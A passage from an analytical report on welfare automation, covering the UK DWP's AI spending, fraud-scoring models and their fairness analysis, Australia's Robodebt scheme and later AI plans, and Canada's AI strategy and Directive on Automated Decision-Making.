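A published entry may also be out of date. Amsterdam last changed its Algorithm Register entry for Smart Check in September 2025, almost two years after ending the project. The entry correctly lists the model as out of use, but still describes it as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate and fairer to almost all groups. It omits the pilot's results.

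## The United Kingdom: AI spending and the welfare department's algorithms

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) administers the State Pension and other benefits for around 23 million people. It has run a fraud model on real benefit claims for about five years, far longer than Amsterdam's pilot lasted. Yet the government has reserved almost no money for benefit administration in its main AI announcements since January 2025.

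### Four announcements

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 urged the public sector to "rapidly pilot and scale" AI products. It recommended that local governments build up their AI capabilities, test prototypes and roll out the ones that work (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026, *Fault Lines*). The plan was a list of recommendations and left most of the funding to the spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years.

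That review, published in June 2025, set aside £2 billion for the plan, much of it for computing capacity and support for British AI companies. DWP separately secured an extra £124 million for its Service Modernisation Programme, which it expects to bring £492 million in additional net benefits. Of the four announcements, this one comes closest to benefit casework, but the programme covers online accounts, shared data and staffing, and its funding is not an AI budget.

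In August 2026 the government opened the first four competitions under a £100 million scheme to buy AI from British start-ups. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) lists the subjects as NHS productivity, efficient computing, defence and the security of AI agents. The scheme is part of Sovereign AI, the government's support programme for domestic AI companies, so adding the £100 million to that programme's budget could count the same money twice.

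The Chancellor announced another package on 24 October 2026, days before the Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, £130 million for two cyber defence projects and £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund. OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which are not public spending. The item closest to DWP's work is £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs.

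| Announcement | Sum | Status when announced | For benefit administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action Plan, January 2025 | No budget of its own | Recommendations | None |
| Spending review, June 2025 | £2bn for the Action Plan | Allocated | None reserved, but £124m separately for DWP's modernisation |
| Competitions, August 2026 | £100m | Open to bids | None of the first four |
| Chancellor's package, October 2026 | £475m in the sums above, plus £10m a year | Pledged ahead of the Budget | None of these sums |

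DWP has a much larger source of money for checking claims. The government has earmarked £6.7 billion for the department's work on fraud and error between 2020–21 and 2028–29, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

### The £45 billion estimate

In January 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* estimated that full digitisation could bring over £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits, compared with the £26 billion a year the public sector spends on digital technology.

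A minister later described three sources of savings: £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £10 billion from reducing fraud through digital compliance and £4 billion from moving services online (Civil Service World, *Automating ‘routine tasks’ could save £36bn a year, DSIT minister says*). These add up to £50 billion, though some of the savings may overlap.

Officials started with an analysis of the civil service and extended it to the whole public sector, adding case studies. This is a large extrapolation, because the civil service employs fewer than one in ten public workers and a nurse's work has little in common with a policy official's. If a post costs £50,000 a year, £36 billion would pay for 720,000 posts, or about 12% of a public workforce of six million. Denmark's target of 30,000 posts is about 4% of its public workforce.

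The £10 billion fraud figure is also ambitious. DWP overpaid about £9.9 billion in 2025–26 through fraud and error combined, so even eliminating all overpayments would save less than that. Much of the £10 billion would have to come from elsewhere, such as tax.

The government called its £45 billion savings estimate conservative and put the upper bound at £72 billion, but set no date for either, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected to the missing timetable and the reliance on "extrapolations and assumptions". The minister had said that a sizeable part of the benefits would be "cashable", meaning money a department could take out of its budget, but that achieving them would need substantial investment, which officials were still working out.

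The Treasury left the estimated £45 billion in savings out of the 2025 spending review. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) records that the minister responsible for public spending, when asked why, called the figure a long-term estimate of potential benefits. That is a good reason not to budget for the savings, but it also means that nobody has to deliver them. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed the figure under "hype" and warned that such projections demoralise civil servants and reward over-optimism. AI systems have improved a great deal since officials made the estimate, so the technical potential may now be higher, but nobody can check progress towards it without a cost or a date.

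### The model for advance payments

People who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their costs until the first payment arrives. DWP used to see every applicant in person first. After it opened online applications, auditors found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth £98–147 million. DWP then added several controls, including a machine-learning model. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its public record of the system, describes how the model works:

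1. The Universal Credit system sends data about the claim to the model as soon as someone requests an advance.
2. The model, which DWP trained on the outcomes of past requests, estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent.
3. High-risk requests go to an employee, mixed with others from a control group. The employee does not see the score and does not know that the model selected the case.
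4. The employee approves or refuses the advance. Someone who is refused can apply again, and the refusal does not decide their Universal Credit claim.

Hiding the score from employees protects against rubber-stamping better than a general instruction to use judgement does, but it also means they can't tell a claimant that a model picked out their request.

DWP says the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample. It describes the sample as high-risk and low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions". If this meant half of each, the ratio would be

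p ÷ ((p + q) ÷ 2) = 2p ÷ (p + q)

where p is the share of high-risk requests that employees refuse and q is the share of low-risk ones. This can never exceed 2. DWP must therefore mean something else, presumably that it sampled the same percentage of each group, which would make the sample representative of all requests.

Even then, a ratio of 2.9 does not measure how often the model's flags are correct, and DWP has not published that figure. DWP estimates that fraud and error affect between £0 and £60 million of the £800 million it pays in advances, or at most 7.5%. If the share of fraudulent requests is similar, at most about 22% of the model's flags are correct (2.9 × 7.5%).

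The financial return is small. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that DWP's most senior official told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 requests that employees refused, or about £700 per refusal. DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model. It argues that its controls as a whole have prevented much more fraud. That may be true, but it would mean that the other controls prevented most of it.

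DWP could save more by making better use of records it already holds. In 2025–26 it overpaid £62 million because it failed to take account of claimants' income from other benefits, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). DWP classes some of these cases as claimants' errors, although its own records show which benefits it pays them. The auditor has disagreed with this classification since 2018–19.

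### The fairness analysis

DWP first mentioned a fairness analysis of the model in an annual report. It wrote that the results raised no "immediate concerns" but did not publish them, which the charity Public Law Project criticised in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity then obtained an 11-page internal analysis under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias.

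The result was the Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering advance requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model refers each group's requests to an employee, and how often those referrals are right. A referral counts as right if the employee refuses the advance, so the second measure depends on employees' judgement. A value of 1 means the group is treated the same as the comparison group, and DWP calls a difference "notable" if the value is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

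| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
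| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 for the oldest group is less alarming than it looks because it is based on only 0.1% of the requests. The result for people aged 55–65 is more troubling, because the model refers them almost three times as often as people aged 35–44 and is wrong about them more often. DWP conceded that for these ages the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

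The model's referrals are correct about as often for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals. But it refers a much larger share of requests from non-UK nationals, so their requests are more than twice as likely to lead to a mistaken referral.

DWP judged the results for couples and for people with an illness "good" because both values are below 1, which is a weak test. Couples' requests are referred by the model and then refused by employees only a fifth as often as single claimants' requests (0.83 × 0.24). But the model refers couples 83% as often, so it sends employees far more of their requests than the refusals justify. The result for couples should have failed DWP's own standard, which is that referrals should match the fraud found in a group.

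The analysis also has large gaps, because age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered DWP's optional equality questions to meet its 70% minimum. DWP therefore has no results for sex, ethnicity or disability as the law defines it, or for combinations such as older migrants. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", Trendall reports. DWP could ask a random sample of claimants for this information separately, though people under suspicion may be reluctant to give it.

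DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. It pointed out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests may resemble honest ones from a particular group. This could explain a disparity, but it doesn't help the honest people whose requests look similar. DWP also said that a wrongly flagged request was typically paid one day late. That is the median, so up to half of these claimants, who asked for an advance because they needed money soon, may have waited longer.

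The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, accepted DWP's assurances in August 2026. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) states that nationality is not an input to the model and that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. The IMA saw classified evidence that it could not publish. However, Amsterdam's model was biased against non-Dutch applicants even though it also left out nationality, and DWP's own figures show a disparity for non-UK nationals as a whole. In July 2026 DWP sent MPs an assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the Public Accounts Committee published that September in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

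### Choosing whom to review

By October 2025 DWP had four more machine-learning models in development. Its pilots have looked for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings and savings, and for errors in housing costs. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), DWP is also testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review, which checks whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. DWP says staff will make all the decisions.

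These reviews saved an estimated £581 million between 2022–23 and 2024–25, already far more than the advances model. But only 20% of the claims that staff reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, against the 24% that DWP had expected, so four out of five reviewed claimants had correct claims. A good model could reduce that number, but a biased one could do much more harm here than with advances, because DWP expects the reviews to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

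In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and what the rates were for each protected group. A minister replied that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). That may be accurate, since the advances model sends requests to an employee and a case review is not formally a fraud investigation, but the reply gave none of the figures the MP needed to judge either system.

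DWP aims to cut overpayments to 2.8% of all welfare spending, including the State Pension, by 2028–29, which adds to the pressure for more checks. The current rate is roughly 3.2%. The auditor's higher figure of 6.0% is not comparable with the target because it excludes the State Pension, where errors are rare.

### Letters and assistants

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also uses AI to read about 25,000 scanned letters and other documents a day. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes two tools. One looks for signs that the writer may need urgent help, for example because of domestic violence or thoughts of suicide, and the other sorts the remaining letters by subject, such as a change of address. Both use BART, a small, freely available language model. The software turns each label into a statement, for example that the letter is about a change of address,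 and BART estimates whether the statement follows from the text.

Neither tool affects anyone's entitlement, and staff review the list of people who may need help. DWP did only limited testing before launch, using at least 15 invented documents per subject, some public examples and two redacted real letters. Staff then checked the output daily and adjusted the thresholds. The record has no figure for how many vulnerable people the scanner misses, but their letters still go through DWP's ordinary process.

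DWP has had less success with generative assistants for casework. It halted trials of A-cubed, meant to summarise rules for job advisers, and Aigent, meant to speed up decisions on a disability benefit, according to the blog post *DWP AI*. *DWP benefits AI tool wins Civil Service innovation challenge* (Horton, 2026) reports that a DWP official won £50,000 of technical support in a civil service competition in May 2026 with a proposal for a new casework assistant.

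Trials of Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, provide the best figures on time saved. The Government Digital Service gave it to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, and users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In its own trial, DWP compared users with colleagues who did not have Copilot and estimated that it saved 19 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade, however, found no robust evidence in its trial that Copilot improved productivity. Its staff made slides faster with Copilot, but the slides were of lower quality, and data analysis took longer.

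Nineteen minutes is about 4% of a working day, so 100 users would save the equivalent of four full-time posts if DWP could pool their time. All three trials used software from 2024, and current assistants can do far more. But staff estimated most of the savings themselves, and saving time on office tasks does not show that claimants get faster or better decisions. In October 2026, the National Audit Office reported in *DWP's approach to innovation* that DWP's experiments, including AI that helps keep child maintenance payments flowing, showed signs of improving service and productivity, but that DWP needed to get better at sharing what it learned.

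### Public records and human decisions

The UK has no equivalent of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Its main transparency measure is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish a description of each tool. The government made these records mandatory for departments in 2024, through guidance rather than law. By April 2026 there were 125 records, 12 of them from DWP.

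DWP published its record for the advances model in December 2025, after years of requests from campaigners. It withheld 17 fields, including the model's name, how often DWP uses it, and almost everything about the training data, saying the details could help criminals. Knowing how much data DWP used seems unlikely to help a fraudster. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework". She points out that these records have no appeal route like the one for people refused information under freedom of information law.

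The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions by replacing the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. An authority can now make significant automated decisions more freely if it informs the person and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which many disability benefits depend on.

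The Act may change less for benefits than for other services, because a 1998 law already lets a computer make social security decisions on the government's behalf. The Act also does little for people flagged by the advances model, because its safeguards cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and a DWP employee decides these cases. Claimants would gain more if DWP had to tell them when a model has selected their case.

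### Bank-account checks

In December 2025 the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act gave DWP the power to make banks check benefit recipients' accounts. DWP sets the criteria, such as savings above a benefit's limit or signs that someone has stayed abroad too long. A bank must search for accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance and meet the criteria. It must then report the account holder's name, the account details and which criterion the account met, but it may not share the person's transactions. The State Pension is exempt.

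These checks target a real source of error. DWP overpays 10% of Pension Credit, the highest rate of any benefit, and the National Audit Office found that more than half of the overpayment comes from undeclared savings or long stays abroad. Banks hold reliable data on savings, and a fixed limit, such as £16,000 for Universal Credit, applies equally to everyone. This makes the checks easier to understand and challenge than a score from a model trained on past suspects.

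The main objection is that banks search the accounts of people who are not suspected of anything. A match can also have an innocent explanation, such as money that belongs to a relative who shares the account, or compensation that the benefit rules ignore. If banks searched the accounts of eight million people and 1% of them matched for such reasons, DWP would have 80,000 honest claimants to clear.

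Big Issue reports that campaigners also fear a separate power in the Act to take money directly from people's accounts to recover debts. The government replies that a human always makes the final decision on fraud and error. According to Beyond the Vote, a site that summarises parliamentary inquiries, the Public Accounts Committee has stressed that DWP must use the bank data proportionately and fairly. It matters a great deal to claimants whether DWP asks them about a match before or after it stops a payment.

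## Australia: Robodebt and the government AI plans that followed

Under Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services raised debts against hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients without first establishing that they owed anything. The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and used rule-based automation, with no machine learning.

### How averaging created false debts

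Australian law calculates benefits from what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that someone who loses work gets help at that time. The tax office's figures from employers covered longer periods, often a whole financial year. The law blog barnoldlaw, in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), reproduces an overview by the Royal Commission, the public inquiry that later investigated the scheme. The process had four steps:

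1. Software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the person had reported to the department.
2. If the two differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period.
4. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the department treated the excess benefit as a debt. It could deduct the money from current benefits, take tax refunds or send debt collectors.

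Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. While unemployed, she receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 in that fortnight. Averaging spreads her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
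|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction: (income − 150) × 0.5 | None | A$425 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$425 |

The false debt comes to A$5,525 over 13 fortnights, although she reported everything correctly. The department could also add a 10% penalty, which here would be A$552.50.

Averaging would have given the right answer if her employer had reported the exact 13 fortnights she worked, but employers only had to state the financial year. Averaging also works for someone who earns the same wage all year, but it fails for people with irregular work, who are more likely to need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that students are a clear example because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

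The department had evidence of the problem before the launch. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That percentage does not show how large the differences were, but it was a strong reason not to demand money based on averaging alone.

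### Who had to prove the debt

Before Robodebt, the department reviewed about 20,000 mismatches a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to state exactly what it had paid. Robodebt moved this work to the recipient. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week.

Recipients had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business or would not help. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

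People who did not reply ended up with a debt. About 60% of people in the 2015 pilots had not responded, and many former recipients had moved or no longer checked their government messages. Replying could also lead to a debt, because some people confirmed that their annual income figure was right without being warned that the department would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts calculated by averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system, according to barnoldlaw.

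The department reported that about 80% of its early letters had resulted in a debt. Critics took this to mean a 20% error rate, which was probably far too low because it counted only the cases that ended without a debt. The woman in the example, whose debt was wrong, would have been among the 80%.

In 2015, before the online system was ready, staff averaged incomes by hand. In early 2017 the department added a manual step before the software could average someone's income. Neither arrangement protected recipients, because the formula was unlawful and gave the same result whether staff or software applied it.

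### The savings and the bill

The government adopted the scheme in its May 2015 budget, as part of a package it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It later extended the checks to more years. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* puts the intended savings at A$4.7 billion, which presumably includes the extensions. Officials had assumed that hundreds of thousands of old mismatches were uncollected debts, but a mismatch is not necessarily an overpayment, and the department's earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money.

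Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, gives the sums the government demanded and recovered. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the Royal Commission, quoted its estimate of the costs.

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings forecast for the original package | 1,700 |
| Savings intended in all | 4,700 |
| Unlawful debts, about 433,000 people | At least 1,763 |
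| Recovered from about 381,000 of them | 751 |
| Savings delivered | 406 |
| Cost of running and winding back the scheme | 971 |
| Net cost, as estimated in 2023 | 565 |
| First class-action settlement, 2021 | 112 |
| Second settlement, 2026 | Up to 548.5 |

Robodebt delivered less than a tenth of the intended savings and cost more than twice what it saved. The second settlement could bring the net cost to about A$1.1 billion.

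In May 2020 the government promised to refund debts calculated by income averaging and cancel those still unpaid. The Royal Commission reports refunds of A$746 million and write-offs of A$1,751 million. Their sum exceeds the total value of the unlawful debts, so the write-offs presumably include debts that people had already repaid. AAP's figure of A$1.2 billion for the first settlement is much higher than the A$112 million in the judgment, probably because it includes refunds and cancelled debts.

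The second settlement came about because the Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen in 2021. Two members of the class action sought to appeal, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled, and the court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Up to A$475 million is for compensation, including A$35 million for the company that funded the appeal. The rest covers legal costs and administering the payments.

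Eligible people can take a fixed A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which can include up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Payments for individual assessments are expected to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 116,000 people had registered, far fewer than the 433,000 who had received unlawful debts. One objector told the court that vulnerable people might not realise they had to register, because the first settlement had not required it.

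### Why it lasted four years

Officials received repeated warnings that averaging was unlawful.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging was consistent with the law | Human services officials left averaging out of the budget proposal and wrote that it needed no new legislation |
| During the scheme | Tribunal members set aside averaged debts | The department corrected those cases but kept the method |
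| 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman asked about legality | Officials gave him a misleading account |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for a debt in a court case | The department recalculated the debt as zero to end the case, and sought more advice |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government settled the next case and stopped raising such debts in November |

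The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. Each successful appeal helped only the person who brought it, and the department kept sending the same demands to other people.

The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled. He had read that averaging needed a change in the law, and he did not ask why the later proposal said otherwise. The Attorney-General's Department summarises findings of intense pressure on officials to deliver savings and of a department that did not want to hear bad news. The evidence also showed that welfare fraud was "miniscule", although ministers had talked about crackdowns for years.

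Families struggled to pay debts they did not owe, and several people with alleged debts died by suicide. By July 2017 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two deaths that families had linked to the scheme, but he did not order a comprehensive review. Justice Beach wrote in 2026 that there were many documented deaths connected to a Robodebt. He thought the case against the government was strong, especially for the period after 2017. But because he was approving a settlement, he did not decide whether individual officials had committed misfeasance, a deliberate or reckless abuse of public power.

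### What the inquiry recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically on automated decisions. In the first, it said the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. It also said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review, that departments should explain the process in plain language on their websites, and that independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. In the second, it said the government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

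Making Robodebt's business rules public might not have been enough to reveal the error. The Ombudsman examined the rules in 2017 and concluded that they accurately reflected the law. An auditor would have needed sound legal advice as well as the formula to find the error.

Other recommendations address that weakness more directly. Every budget proposal should state whether it needs a change in the law, and ministers should receive any legal advice on that point. Agencies should document the assumptions behind expected savings from compliance checks. The tribunal should publish important first-level decisions, and departments should be legally required to help the Ombudsman.

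In November 2023 the *Government Response* accepted 56 of the Robodebt inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle. The inquiry's official list has 57 because it includes a closing observation about the secrecy of Cabinet documents. Accepting the two recommendations on automation committed the government to very little, since the inquiry recommended only that it "consider" reform. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* also reported this as a commitment to consider reform.

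### What the AI plans fund and promise

The Australian Government released its *National AI Plan* in December 2025. The plan is linked to more than A$460 million in existing funding, according to the accountancy magazine INTHEBLACK. That total includes over A$362 million for research grants and A$17 million to help smaller businesses adopt AI. The government had also pledged A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute, according to SBS's *Government announces long-awaited national plan for artificial intelligence*. None of these three items is for welfare administration.

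The law firm Hall & Wilcox explains in *The great enabler* that the plan makes each agency responsible for its own AI projects and for dealing with any harm they cause. The plan also emphasises transparency and human oversight of automated decisions.

A separate AI plan for the public service will give staff more access to AI, including a tool called GovAI Chat, according to realsafety's *New Australian Public Service AI Plan* (2025). The deliverables in the Australian Government's *Appendix A* include an updated policy on responsible AI use, a tool for assessing the impact of AI systems, and a committee to oversee AI across the public service. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Data and Digital Government Strategy 2025 Implementation Plan* (2025) promises that AI will make digital services faster and more personalised.

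Services Australia, which succeeded the Department of Human Services, has its own *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2025). The strategy covers conventional automation as well as AI, which is sensible after Robodebt. The agency wants to automate predictable work so that staff have more time for people with complex needs. One of its six priorities is "contemporary legislation and simplified policy". The agency admits that it still has problems with public trust and legislation, according to Information Age's *Services Australia releases AI and automation strategy*.

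Services Australia's current uses of automation and AI are modest. Its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* lists writing letters, issuing concession cards, filling in customer records and processing some basic claims with predictable outcomes. The agency has also tried machine learning on fraud and debt, but iTnews' *Services Australia describes fraud, debt-related machine learning use cases* reported that this work was a "long, long way" from being ready for production.

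### Which safeguards are binding

Australian law already provides some protection. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells officials preparing new legislation that a computer needs express legislative authority to make a decision under an Act. Use of the computer must also comply with the ordinary principles of legality, fairness, rationality and transparency.

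From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also include details about automated decisions (HSF Kramer, *What is ADM?*, 2025). The privacy regulator was still developing guidance on this duty in July 2026, when it received the Law Council of Australia's *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026).

| Safeguard | Status | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Express authority for a computer to decide | Legal requirement | A lawful power to automate does not make the formula lawful |
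| Details in privacy policies | Legal duty from 10 December 2026 | Covers general use, not individual cases |
| Public service AI policy and impact assessments | Government policy | May not cover simple software like Robodebt's |
| Human checks and pausing faulty systems | Services Australia's own commitment | The agency decides when a human check is needed |

The last row comes from Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement*. The agency promises a human check of AI output "where appropriate" and an immediate pause for any system that stops meeting its assurance requirements. The promise to pause is valuable, but the agency would be judging its own system, and the department that ran Robodebt insisted for years that nothing was wrong.

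### The law that is still missing

The government has been slow to develop a general legal framework for automated decision-making. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* opened a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In its August 2025 summary, *Automated decision-making reform*, the department was still "considering" a framework. On 21 July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead the development of one (Pollock 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

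Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. The framework recommended in 2023 still does not exist, according to her page *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Her bill would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable, with stricter controls for high-risk uses. It would generally prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists the bill as still before parliament, with no recorded vote, and private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

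Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) notes that automated decisions are spreading to aged care and disability services, and says the government has made no commitment to safeguards. The second claim is somewhat overstated, given the July announcement, but work on a framework gives claimants no rights they can use.

### Has Australia learned from Robodebt?

There is good evidence that the government has learned something from Robodebt. It repaid the money, agreed to much more compensation and accepted changes to the budget process that had allowed the scheme through. Services Australia now describes what it automates, and it automates only simple claims. Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of income averaging influenced a 2018 decision against it. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, he argues that the reforms protect individual rights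 better and could help with systemic harm, though they remain untested. He thinks they do little about the deeper structural causes.

The use of automated penalties for jobseekers supports both views. The employment department began suspending some of the most severe penalties more than two years ago because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy correctly. This was a much better response than Robodebt's critics received in 2017. But the department planned to resume the penalties in the last week of October 2026, after IT changes and better staff guidance, according to *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026). Welfare advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions.

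Individual appeals may not catch the next large error any faster. Generative AI could help claimants write appeals, but Boughey (2026) reports in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. An agency that can make thousands of decisions a week could overwhelm these bodies.

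Robodebt was already unlawful, so a general law would not necessarily have prevented it. The more important missing reform is probably an independent auditor with access to an agency's legal advice and the power to stop a system. The Royal Commission recommended powers to monitor and audit systems, but not to stop them. An auditor without that power could find another error like Robodebt's income averaging and still have to wait for the department, a minister or a court to act.

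## Canada: a binding rule for automated decisions and a public register

Since 2019, Canada has had a general rule for automated decisions by federal departments, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Australia still has no such rule. The directive comes from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. Departments must follow it, but it is not an Act of Parliament, and it predates the government's current AI strategies.

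### The 2026 strategy and public services

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a new national AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. The full text, published by the Government of Canada as *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, contains two actions for public services. An Office of Digital Transformation will speed up the purchase and delivery of AI across the federal government, and a fellowship programme will recruit technical staff. The strategy gives no funding amount or date for either. Andrews (2026) reports in *New national AI strategy promises more use of the technology* that the government did not explain how the office would operate.

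Most of the strategy's money is for companies and research. The government pledges C$700 million for computing power for smaller firms, C$500 million for a fund to invest in technology companies, C$500 million for regional business programmes and C$200 million for a health "mission". *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (Aldane, 2026) puts the strategy's total at more than C$2 billion, including measures already announced. Adding up the individual pledges could count some money twice, because two C$100 million pledges for health data may be the same money as the C$200 million health mission. The item closest to welfare is C$50 million over five years, from the 2025 budget, for AI job matching in the government's Job Bank.

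Canada's strategy, unlike Denmark's, sets no target for hours or posts saved in the public sector. But the 2025 budget includes plans to cut about 40,000 federal posts and save C$60 billion over five years, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a consultancy's article in The Button Newsletter. Departments therefore have a strong reason to look for savings from automation.

The strategy's main safeguard for public services is a "human-in-the-loop" approach to "meaningful decisions and tasks", which the government does not define. The government also expects AI systems "will make consequential decisions about Canadians' lives", including in public services. It promises to continue reviewing the Privacy Act, which governs its own use of personal data. The strategy does not mention the Directive.

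A separate AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service, published in March 2025, matters more to benefit agencies. Two weeks after Carney's announcement, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister, still described the 2025 strategy as the guide for departments. The strategy's actions include a centre of expertise, shared tools, the removal of legal barriers and a "think AI" approach in all planning and funding requests. The briefing lists two uses of AI in benefits, both at Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC). One reduces a backlog of Employment Insurance recalculations, and the other looks for possible misuse of Old Age Security, the state pension. The briefing gives no budget for either.

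### Which systems the Directive covers

The Directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the law that created it. This is a large gap for families, since the agency pays the Canada Child Benefit.

The rule covers any system that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's rights, privileges or interests, even if an official has the final say. This includes a tool that summarises a claimant's file for the official who decides on eligibility, and one that estimates the probability of fraud. The rule also covers pilots if their output affects real people.

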